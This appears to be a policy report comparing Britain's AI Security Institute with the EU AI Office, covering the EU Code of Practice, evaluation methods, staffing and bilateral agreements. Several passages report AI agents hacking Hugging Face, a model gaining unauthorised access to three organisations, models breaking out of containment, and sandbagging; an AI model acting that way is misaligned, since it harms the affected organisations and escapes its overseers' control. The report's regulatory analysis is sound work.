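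But the UN panel had not found that the February scenario had come true. The panel uses a broader definition, under which loss of control means that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" a system. This definition does not require that regaining control be almost impossible, and OpenAI did stop its agents. The panel also declined to predict a severe loss of control. A reader who compares the two texts without checking the definitions would overestimate how far expert opinion had moved in seven months. Because Bengio chairs both groups, the second judgement is not a fully independent check on the first.

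The AI Office's full powers took effect that August. A regulator that relied on the February text then would have underestimated what AI agents could do in a network, while AISI had newer results of its own.

### Official use

British officials present and recommend the report. AISI listed the interim version as the third of its "products" in May 2024, alongside its Inspect software. The technology secretary sent the first full edition to Chi Onwurah, the committee chair, with a letter that DSIT published, stressing that people can enjoy AI's benefits safely only if the risks are managed. In his foreword to the second edition, AI minister Kanishka Narayan links a shared understanding of AI to trust and adoption.

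None of these examples shows a finding changing a decision. The ministers mostly use the report to support a position they already hold, that safe AI is good for growth. British ministers also need the report less than ministers in most other countries do, because AISI can brief them directly and share confidential results.

The International AI Safety Report and the AI Act use "systemic risk" differently, which is an obstacle for the AI Office. In the Act, the term covers dangers such as help with a biological weapon. The report uses it for the effects of widespread AI use, such as lost jobs or weaker critical thinking, and puts weapons under malicious use. A Commission official who searched the report for "systemic risks" would therefore find the chapter on the labour market. The report notes the difference in a footnote.

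The International AI Safety Report also doesn't set the threshold a regulator needs, beyond which a risk is unacceptable. On loss of control, it says that it remains difficult to determine when a model would be dangerous enough to justify mandatory measures. The AI Office can cite the report as evidence that a risk is real, which would help it show that a demand on a company is proportionate, but it would have to find the threshold elsewhere.

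### The choice of risks and experts

The first full edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second leaves these out and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. This brings its scope closer to the priorities of AISI, which does not focus on bias either, and further from those of the EU, whose AI Act requires model providers to have a copyright policy. AISI's place in the secretariat may have influenced the change.

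Bengio writes that he and his colleagues narrowed the scope for other reasons. After extensive consultation, they decided that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and they wanted to complement the UN panel. His account is believable. The Bletchley governments had originally asked for a narrow review of frontier AI, so the first full edition was arguably the exception. The UN panel has also taken up many of the other subjects. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven areas, including human rights, child safety and the environment, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The narrower scope suits Britain better than Brussels, but there is no public evidence that AISI asked for it.

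Bengio told Transformer, in an interview about the second edition, that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or hold on to political power. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes in his foreword that the report reviews the concentration of power, but the table of contents has no section on it.

The choice of experts is easier to defend. Bengio, who as chair has the last word on the text, has strong views and has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI, but he did not pick only people who agree with him. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, argue together that AI is a "normal" technology that will spread slowly. Yann LeCun, who has dismissed talk of an existential threat as "complete B.S.", is not a named contributor, but the text does set out the view that such outcomes are implausible.

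The UK government went too far when it claimed "no industry or government influence" over the first full edition. On the same page it praised the "valuable input" of industry leaders during the review, and the panel consisted of government nominees. The authors can fairly claim that nobody outside the team could force a change. The reviewers of the second edition included the companies whose models it assesses, and the authors have not published a record of which comments they accepted.

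## The EU Code of Practice and British evaluation methods

The International AI Safety Report leaves open how much risk from an AI model is too much. Under the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, each provider sets its own risk limits, justifies them to the AI Office and tests its models against them. The Code's rules on testing often resemble AISI's published methods, either because its drafters borrowed from AISI or because both drew on the same company policies and American guidance.

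The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the European Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts their number at 5 to 15 companies worldwide. Signing the Code isn't conclusive proof that a company complies with the AI Act, but a company that doesn't sign must show its compliance in some other way.

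### How the experts drafted it

The European Commission opened the process on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. According to the chairs' own statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Commission appointed them as independent experts. Nine people from three working groups wrote this chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. (At least one of the vice-chairs had worked for the British government.)

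The chairs published drafts in November, December and March. Participants had only two weeks to respond to the first draft and until 30 March to respond to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which came out on 11 March. The chairs also met providers in separate workshops. They finished the Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act.

The list of risks changed considerably during drafting. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation, AI that automates AI research, and large-scale discrimination. The final list has only the first four. Automated AI research became one of many model capabilities that might cause a risk, and discrimination became an example that providers must consider. A provider may conclude that its model poses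 no systemic risk of discrimination, but it can't drop any of the four listed risks.

In March 2025, Benifei (2025) and other politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, complaining that the draft Code confused the criteria for deciding which models count as risky with the risks those models pose to society. They urged her to reject any Code that failed to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. The shorter list is closer to AISI's remit, but no public evidence connects AISI with the change.

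### What a provider has to do

A provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will handle systemic risk across its models, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before it releases a model, it works through the steps that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, spread over ten commitments:

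1. Identify the risks. The provider takes the four listed risks as given and looks for others, for instance to public health or fundamental rights. It writes scenarios for how each could cause harm.
2. Analyse them. It gathers outside information, runs evaluations, works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".
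3. Decide whether they are acceptable. For each of the four, the provider must have defined measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin for errors in its tests.
4. Reduce them. If a risk is too high, the provider holds back, restricts or withdraws the model, adds safeguards and goes through the assessment again.
5. Report to the AI Office. The office receives a Model Report by the day of release, with all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the office believes that a provider is acting in good faith, the full report may come up to 15 business days later, but an interim one is due without delay.
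6. Keep watching. The provider monitors the model after release, reports serious incidents and normally updates the report on its most capable models every six months.

Step 3 is the weakest, because the company writes the criteria that its own model has to meet. A company with lax tiers could follow all the steps and still release a dangerous model. The AI Office sees the tiers and the reasons for them, so it can object, but it has to make the case for a stricter limit itself.

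Providers can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. A model qualifies if it scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks and the provider foresees no materially different danger and knows of no difference that would add to the risk. Models released before 10 July 2025 can serve as the comparison if the provider knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks unacceptable. This saves work on minor models, but poor capability elicitation could make a new model look safer than it is. Samwald and colleagues ask for a wide safety margin to cover such errors.

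### What counts as a sound evaluation

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, a requirement the Network's members cite in their July 2026 guide. The earlier joint tests show why all three matter.

Internal validity means that the result is correct within the test itself. Hacking tasks lacked this validity when an agent could not solve them because it had no internet access. To improve internal validity, Samwald and colleagues suggest using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions and closely reading what the model did.

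A test result has external validity if it is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. AISI's 32-step attack test falls short of this standard if its practice network has no defenders. A provider can address this by documenting how the test differs from the real setting.

An evaluation is reproducible if others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider can show this by having outsiders repeat the test or by securely sharing its data and code with the AI Office. A reproducible result can still be incorrect, as the wrong file name in the agent exercise showed.

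The three demands can also conflict. If a provider hires security staff to defend the practice network, the test becomes more realistic, but nobody can repeat it exactly because the defenders will act differently next time.

During elicitation, the provider must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and must reproduce the tools and settings it expects customers to use. The testers need access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days suitable for most risks and methods.

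### The chapter beside AISI's methods

| Subject | Safety and Security chapter | AISI's published work | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mainly chemical and biological | Match, but the chapter is wider |
| Cyberattack | Help with large, sophisticated attacks | Hacking tasks and practice networks | Match |
| Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Tests of enabling abilities, such as self-copying | Match in subject |
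| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful people | Experiments on political persuasion | Partial match |
| Discrimination | Providers must consider it | Outside AISI's focus | Only in the chapter |
| Elicitation | A standard to reach, no fixed procedure | A protocol that splits the test items three ways | Same aim, AISI more specific |
| Safeguard testing | Providers test safeguards against attempts to break them | AISI tries to break them and tells the developer | Match |
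| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | AISI is one, if the developer agrees | Different role |
| Safety cases | A written justification, without the term | Templates and research | Similar idea, looser form |
| "Security" | Protecting the model from theft and leaks | Protecting the public from dangerous uses of AI, among other things | Different meaning |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Its author divides a large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. To argue that a model can't give a beginner serious help with a cyberattack, for example, a developer might claim that the model failed a set of hacking tasks, that a real attack would be harder than those tasks, and that an attacker could not get more out of the model than the testers did. If any of these claims is false, the argument fails, and a reader can see where. In 2024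 AISI and outside researchers published a template for this kind of cyberattack argument.

Under the Code, a provider must give "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A good safety case would meet this requirement, but so might an essay in which the weakest assumption is hard to find. The AI Office has a small staff and has to compare reports from several companies, so it would benefit from AISI's more rigid format.

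AISI might qualify as one of the Code's outside evaluators. Such evaluators must have expertise, good information security and independence from the provider, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. These requirements do not exclude a foreign government body. A developer that had let AISI test a model could attach AISI's report to its own, as far as confidentiality allowed. It is not known whether the AI Office would accept this. If it did, any agreement between the two bodies about that model would be based on a single set of tests.

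The requirement also has a large exception for providers that search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still find no qualified evaluator. They may go ahead without one but must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The first draft gave the AI Office a role closer to that of AISI, which regularly tests models before release. Oliver and colleagues wanted independent experts, "such as" the AI Office, to do this testing. The final version of the chapter leaves it to the provider and its outside evaluators, although the Commission can still evaluate a model under the AI Act.

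### A cyberattack under both systems

A developer about to release a model that is good at hacking could let AISI test it first. AISI would give the model increasingly difficult hacking tasks and then the 32-step attack. It would also try to get past the model's safeguards. The developer would receive a list of weaknesses and have no further obligations to AISI. Ministers would receive advice, and the public might see a chart of steps completed, probably without the tricks that defeated the safeguards.

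In the EU, the same developer has to describe the harms it fears its model could cause. It might describe a small criminal group using the model to break into a hospital's network. Its testers must then be at least as good as that group at getting results out of the model.

The developer also needs a tier, perhaps "completes the practice attack in at least half of its attempts". If the model succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, its measured rate of 40 percent is below the tier. But with so few attempts, the typical error from chance is about 11 points (√(0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.11), so the true rate could easily be 50 percent. If the developer's previous model also improved by 10 points after release because outsiders built better tools for it, a sensible safety margin would place the new model in the tier.

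The developer could respond by limiting the riskiest functions to vetted users or monitoring for suspicious requests, and would then have to reassess the risk. It must also protect the model from theft, unless the model is weaker than one that anyone can already download. It must plan for attackers including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model that makes hackers more capable may raise this standard, because the developer must consider its model's abilities when deciding whom to guard against.

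All of this goes into the Model Report, which the AI Office receives unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. American or British law could therefore keep some results on cyberattacks out of the report. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders may learn more about a model's hacking capabilities from AISI than from the AI Office.

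If something goes wrong after release, the provider has a few days to make a first report:

| What the model led to | Days after the provider learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 |

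The reporting period begins as soon as a provider reasonably suspects an incident. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. AISI has no comparable right to be told about incidents and depends on developers or the press for that information.

### Influence or common sources

There seems to be no public record that AISI commented on any of the drafts, but this is only weak evidence that it did not, since most submissions are not public. AISI could have commented, because the first draft's feedback form, which a trade body called The App Association (2024) filled in, had a category for a "European or international observer", and the European Commission counted international observers among the roughly 1,000 participants. The American government did send comments, according to MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of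 practice is helpful*.

The chapter does not name AISI. Under the AI Act, the drafters must take account of "international approaches", which Oliver and colleagues took to include standards or metrics from AI safety institutes. In the final version, Samwald and colleagues mention only the Network, once and under its old name. Providers must consider its information about risks if the AI Office has endorsed the Network for that purpose, but no such endorsement seems to be public. By contrast, the drafters cite by title a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting AI models from theft.

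Later guidance does not refer to AISI either. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a long interpretation of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Its summary cites best practices from other safety-critical industries.

Three older sources explain most of the resemblance. By 2024, leading developers had safety frameworks that tied levels of capability to stronger safeguards. These overlap with the Code enough for one document to serve both purposes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the chapter and then on a collection of elements common to company policies. A November version also covers California's law on frontier AI. Both examples came after the Code, so they show only that the texts are compatible. The evidence that companies influenced the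 drafters is that the companies' frameworks came before the Code.

A second source is the commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Six months later, Oliver and colleagues asked for a tier at which risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The wording is so close that coincidence is unlikely. Britain co-hosted the summit, so this is probably British influence on the Code. But it came through diplomacy and concerned thresholds, which AISI's testing methods barely address.

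American guidance is the third source. In July 2024 the American institute published a draft through NIST advising developers to anticipate misuse, measure it, protect models from theft, check the risk before release and monitor it afterwards. The Code follows nearly the same order. NIST's later work on benchmarks was also the main basis for the Network's guide, so American officials supplied ideas to both sides.

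The text gives little reason to think that the drafters worked from AISI's documents, because AISI's more unusual methods are hard to find in it. Samwald and colleagues mention "train-test splits", but as a way to keep test questions out of a model's training data, whereas AISI uses its three-way split to guard against overtuned prompts. The term "safety case" is absent. The requirements that do match AISI's methods, such as strong elicitation and tests of safeguards under attack, were already common among people who test models. AISI helped to spread those practices and may have influenced the drafters that way.

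AISI could have more influence on how companies apply the chapter. Providers must often use methods that are at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. If AISI publishes a clearly better way to test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the AI Office could expect providers to match it with no change to the Code. The Code may also influence British testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. If so, developers who prepare tests for the AI Office would have little reason to prepare a separate set for AISI.

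### Enforcement since August 2026

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral had committed to signing the Code by 30 July 2025, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* (2025), a page on a personal website. For the next year the AI Office could not enforce the rules. Mätzler describes its approach in that period as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents providers, so he saw this at first hand, but he also has a commercial interest in keeping them as clients.

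When its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission listed the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Code's four risks and a fifth, threats to fundamental rights. Companies would therefore have been unwise to treat the Code's four as a complete list. AISI has no equivalent of the fifth risk.

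The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August, perhaps because they went out in batches. More than 30 companies had to supply summaries of their training data and explain how they comply with copyright rules. Other requests concerned safety and security. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, the basis for the Safety and Security chapter.

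Virkkunen described the safety requests at a summit in Dublin in October. They dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The two companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the office had found them insufficient.

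All three subjects correspond to parts of the chapter, and the AI Office can check a company's paperwork on each of them before running its own tests. A request about external evaluation could bring in AISI's work indirectly, if a company cites an AISI test in its answer.

Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the incidents happened during testing, while the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market. The Code supports a broad reading, since signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's legal powers, so a company could argue that the promise goes further than the law.

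If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq notes. It has started to prepare for this. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, and Mätzler says the post is meant to support model testing and evaluation. As of early December 2026, the office does not seem to have published any company's answers, announced its own evaluation or fined anyone under these rules.

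## People who have worked on both sides

Only three people are publicly known to have moved directly between the two bodies, one to the AI Office and two to AISI. A larger group has looser ties through British universities or advisory work. Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, came from the University of Oxford, not from AISI.

### Direct moves

Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the AI Office. She has a background in biology and worked at AISI on the convergence of AI and the life sciences, according to CPDP's conference biography, *Friederike Grosse-Holz*. She had changed jobs by the autumn of 2025, when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* named her among the safety unit's technical recruits. The biography gives her title as Lead of AI Safety, which is probably a technical role below the head of the unit. Someone else was appointed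 head that December.

Transformer found from public LinkedIn posts that at least two people went the other way in 2025. It did not name them or say what their jobs were.

The two bodies had roughly 375 staff in total at the time, so fewer than one in a hundred are known to have switched. The real number may be higher, especially since 2025, because few job changes at this level make the news and not everyone posts about them.

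### Recruits from British universities

Abate is Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Jan Brauner, who joined earlier from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, was the safety unit's first staff member.

An Oxford post is a much weaker link to AISI than a job at AISI. An academic may know AISI's published work and some of its staff without having seen how it runs a test. Abate's methods also differ somewhat from AISI's. He studies how to verify and control systems whose behaviour is partly random, which often means proving mathematically that a system stays within set limits. AISI mostly runs a model many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. If his background influences the AI Office's methods, those methods could become less like AISI's just as easily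 as more like them.

### Experts who have served both

Yoshua Bengio has the clearest ties to both sides, though in advisory roles. He was on AISI's advisory board in its first months, according to Petropoulos and Reddel's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which AISI helps to run. For the EU, he chaired the working group on technical safeguards for the Code of Practice and now sits on the AI Act's scientific panel. Where the report and the Code describe loss of control in similar terms, this is partly because he helped to write both.

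There is less evidence about the Code's eight vice-chairs. At least one, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had worked for the British government. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists him as a vice-chair in Bengio's working group, but it includes only names and working groups, so it can't establish whether he or any other vice-chair had worked at AISI.

Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair, co-wrote the March 2025 brief by Thurnherr and colleagues on how AISI and the AI Office could work together. She and her co-authors note that work on the brief began before her work on the Code and was unrelated to it.

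### The AI Act's scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms that the Commission can renew. The Commission lists two of them, Adam Gleave and Jacob Hilton, as British, and nothing in its list connects either of them with AISI.

By law, at least 80 percent of the experts must come from the EU or the associated EFTA and EEA countries, and no country may have more than three, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A panel of 60 can therefore include at most 12 people from elsewhere. The Commission chose ten, including the two Britons.

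However, nationality is a poor guide to where the members work. The panel's Irish chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belongs to a Cambridge research centre, as do Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, according to the University of Cambridge. Abate was also on the panel, and the University of Essex's *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) adds Haralambos Mouratidis. At least five members therefore have ties to British universities, but the Commission lists none of them as British. Of the three Italians, only one lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*.

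(The Commission's list still included Abate in November, after he had become the office's adviser. Either he holds both roles or the list is out of date. The difference matters a little, since the panel is supposed to advise the office independently.)

By a simple majority, the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a model that it suspects of posing a systemic risk. With the support of a third of its members, or 20 people, it can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. Its experts may also carry out evaluations for the Commission. The panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen on 9 October and has since helped with enforcement by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken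 out of containment and explain whether the EU was affected and what they had changed.

Scientists at British universities belong to a panel that helps the EU question AI companies, while AISI has no power to demand answers from them. There is no public record of who proposed which question. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed its future work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. AISI also studies most of these topics.

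### Citizenship and security vetting

With few exceptions, the AI Office recruits only EU citizens. A European Commission notice from December 2024 for two contract posts required applicants to be citizens of a member state. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) lists the same requirement for the adviser's post. Since Brexit, this rule has normally excluded British testers at AISI who don't also hold EU citizenship, but not their German or Irish colleagues.

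EU rules allow the institutions to employ non-EU nationals under certain conditions, but the Commission has reason to be cautious. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition. She withdrew after a backlash in which Emmanuel Macron and others objected to her nationality (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*).

AISI is more open and, according to its *Careers* page, can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor their visas. Its other roles follow civil service rules, which require, for example, Commonwealth citizenship or settled status in Britain. A policy officer from Malta, a Commonwealth country, would therefore qualify more easily than one from Austria.

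Security vetting further limits who can join the AI Security Institute. The two lower clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten or more. Not every role needs clearance, but the Institute's advertisement *Research Scientist*, for work on chemical and biological risks, requires Developed Vetting and states that this largely limits the job to UK nationals. Most of the AI Office's staff could not take that post, even though weapons risks are among the subjects on which the two bodies most need to exchange information.

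### Pay and speed

AISI can pay technical staff more than the normal civil service scale permits by adding a "technical allowance" to their base pay. *Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute job advertisement with a September 2026 deadline, offers the most senior researchers up to £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 allowance.

The Commission's pay scales are more rigid. The December 2024 contract posts were in Function Group IV. The Joint Research Centre (2026) offered basic pay of €4,449 to €6,445 a month for a finance job in the same group. The table below converts AISI figures to euros at €1.15 to the pound.

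| Post | Advertised or estimated annual pay | In euros |
|---|---|---|
| AISI technical staff, lowest band | £65,000–75,000 | About 75,000–86,000 |
| AISI technical staff, highest band | £145,000 | About 167,000 |
| Commission contract staff, Function Group IV | €4,449–6,445 a month | About 53,000–77,000 |
| AI Office lead scientific adviser | €13,500–15,000 a month | 162,000–180,000 |

AISI's lowest pay band starts near the top of the basic pay range for the Commission's contract staff. The gap in take-home pay is smaller, because EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax and may get an allowance for living abroad. There is hardly any gap at the top, where the adviser's job may even pay more. Neither body can match pay at the leading AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, according to Transformer.

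Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Commission recruitment takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, suspected that the Commission has an unwritten preference for a spread of nationalities. In a notice for its digital department, the European Commission (2025) encouraged applicants from 15 under-represented countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, but promised to recruit on merit and reserve no posts.

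AISI's founders set it up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. Many of the Europeans the AI Office would like to hire already live in London or Cambridge, so they could join AISI without moving to Brussels.

More people may move from the AI Office to AISI later, because the Commission's contracts are time-limited. The posts advertised in December 2024 came with one-year contracts that could be extended to a maximum of six years. Anyone who started in spring 2025 will have to find another job by spring 2031, and AISI would be an obvious place to apply.

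### Senior posts left empty

The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half. Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, got the job in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

The adviser's post took longer to fill. The Commission first searched among its own staff and those of other EU institutions. Petropoulos and Reddel objected at the time that the institutions were very unlikely to employ a suitable scientist, and that without one the office would struggle to attract other technical staff. The Commission found nobody suitable and opened the search to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*.

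The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence (CNECT.ADV03)* (2024) invited outside applications from 15 November to 13 December 2024, and dozens of people applied. The post was still empty a year later, and Abate was appointed only around the start of enforcement in August 2026. The citizenship rule and the slow procedure seem more likely causes of the delay than low pay, since the salary was comparable to AISI's best, but the Commission has not explained the delay in public.

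Both posts were vacant in July 2025, when the AI Office ran hacking tests alongside AISI and Australia. Its more junior staff must have managed the technical side without either of the people meant to lead such work. This speaks well of them, but the vacancies also left AISI's senior scientists without a permanent counterpart in Brussels to settle questions of method with.

### What people can take with them

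Someone who has run tests at AISI knows things that are hard to learn from its publications, such as how long it takes to repair a broken test environment, which early signs suggest an agent is stuck, and whom to call at a developer when the model stops responding. The most useful knowledge for a regulator may be what to ask for. A former tester would tell the AI Office to request complete transcripts and a version of the model with few safeguards, because a summary of scores leaves out too much.

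AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, and such duties normally continue after people leave. If a tester had seen an unreleased model help with a weapon, she could not tell new colleagues in Brussels, and the AI Office would have to get the information from the developer. Members of the scientific panel have also signed confidentiality declarations, so Bengio can't pass on to AISI what he learns on the panel.

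In practice, a former tester who knows of a secret weakness may suggest testing for it without saying why, and nobody could easily tell that the suggestion came from more than ordinary expertise. Such knowledge also goes out of date quickly. For example, anyone who left AISI in 2025 did so before models first completed its 32-step attack in the spring of 2026.

There seems to be no public record of a formal exchange scheme between the two bodies, although some of Britain's agreements with other governments provide for exchanges. Thurnherr and colleagues proposed such a scheme in March 2025, together with joint funding to train researchers, but thought the two bodies should keep competing for staff in some areas. The three known moves look more like competition than exchange. A seconded official eventually returns and can teach both employers something, whereas AISI lost Grosse-Holz when the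 AI Office hired her.

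## Formal agreements and the sharing of confidential information

As of early December 2026, AISI and the AI Office do not seem to have a formal agreement with each other. Neither has announced one, although AISI has partnerships with its counterparts in several countries. In November Britain and the EU agreed to launch a wider Digital Partnership that could cover AI safety. Even under a good agreement, laws or contracts would limit what each body could pass on, because much of what it knows comes from companies.

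### From the 2025 summit to the Digital Partnership

British and EU leaders held their first summit on 19 May 2025. Their joint statement did not explicitly mention digital policy, according to *EU-UK digital cooperation*, a research note for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). A separate security and defence partnership promised more cooperation on cyber issues and critical infrastructure. Niestadt writes that Britain and the EU collaborate on AI safety through AISI and the AI Office, but her examples are international projects with many members, such as the AI safety reports.

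The leaders went further in Brussels on 20 November 2026. techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* quotes paragraph 54 of their statement, which commits them to a Digital Partnership in areas that "could cover" artificial intelligence, "including AI security and safety". techUK is a trade association that had long campaigned for such a partnership. Both sides intend to launch the partnership early in 2027. ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reports that they have not yet settled its structure or function. It also quotes the leaders on "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", so common rules on AI are unlikely.

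The words "could cover" leave AI optional, and the paragraph names neither AISI nor the AI Office. AI safety was also a small part of the summit. The UK government's press release on the deal, *'Costs cut'*, opens with food, carbon markets, young people, migration and defence.

AISI and the AI Office did not need a summit to make a formal arrangement. In May 2024 DG CONNECT, the directorate-general that includes the AI Office, signed an administrative arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Niestadt reports that they planned joint training, expert dialogues and studies on subjects such as the protection of minors. The politics of Brexit therefore can't fully explain why AISI has no such arrangement. A more likely reason is that AISI does not enforce any laws, whereas Ofcom and DG CONNECT both enforce laws on online platforms and have similar cases to discuss.

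### Both turned to Washington first

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), says the two countries' institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They also meant to share information "across the breadth of their activities". The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* says the institutes would work "seamlessly" together.

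The institutes soon did more on testing than they had promised. Thurnherr and colleagues note that by March 2025 the institutes had jointly evaluated a model before its release. But the memorandum gave AISI little protection against a change of policy in Washington. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI.

The Commission was making plans with the Americans in the same week of April 2024. A spokesperson told the news service Science|Business that the AI Office and the American institute would exchange scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and technological trends. The spokesperson said the Commission was "in close contact" with Britain on AI safety and that the EU would continue to work with it on AI, both bilaterally and in bodies such as the G7. The exchange with the Americans took the form of "technical dialogues",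 according to Thurnherr and colleagues. It is unclear whether the dialogues have continued since the American institute became CAISI.

In 2024, both AISI and the AI Office had a more formal tie to the American institute than to each other. This may be partly because the EU and the United States already had a Trade and Technology Council, which met regularly and where officials could announce such ties.

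### Britain's agreements with other countries

Britain has since made or renewed several agreements. When AISI showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, other governments took notice. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many were "extremely interested in working with us", Reuters reported.

The table compares the published texts, which for the United States and Australia are only summaries of the memoranda. The full versions may contain more.

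| Partner | Information sharing | Joint tests | Staff exchanges | Secure channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, April 2024 | All activities, within laws and contracts | At least one, on a public model | To be explored | Not mentioned |
| Australia, May 2026 | Capabilities, risks, testing practice | Joint research on testing | Possible | Not mentioned |
| Germany, 2026 | Evaluation practice | Not mentioned | Exchanges of "knowledge and expertise" | Not mentioned |
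| Canada, October 2026 | Capabilities, risks, methods, resilience | Coordinated evaluations to be explored | To be explored | Five Eyes |
| Norway, November 2026 | Capabilities, risks, testing practice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | National cyber agencies, for cyber topics |
| EU, planned for 2027 | Open | Open | Open | Open |

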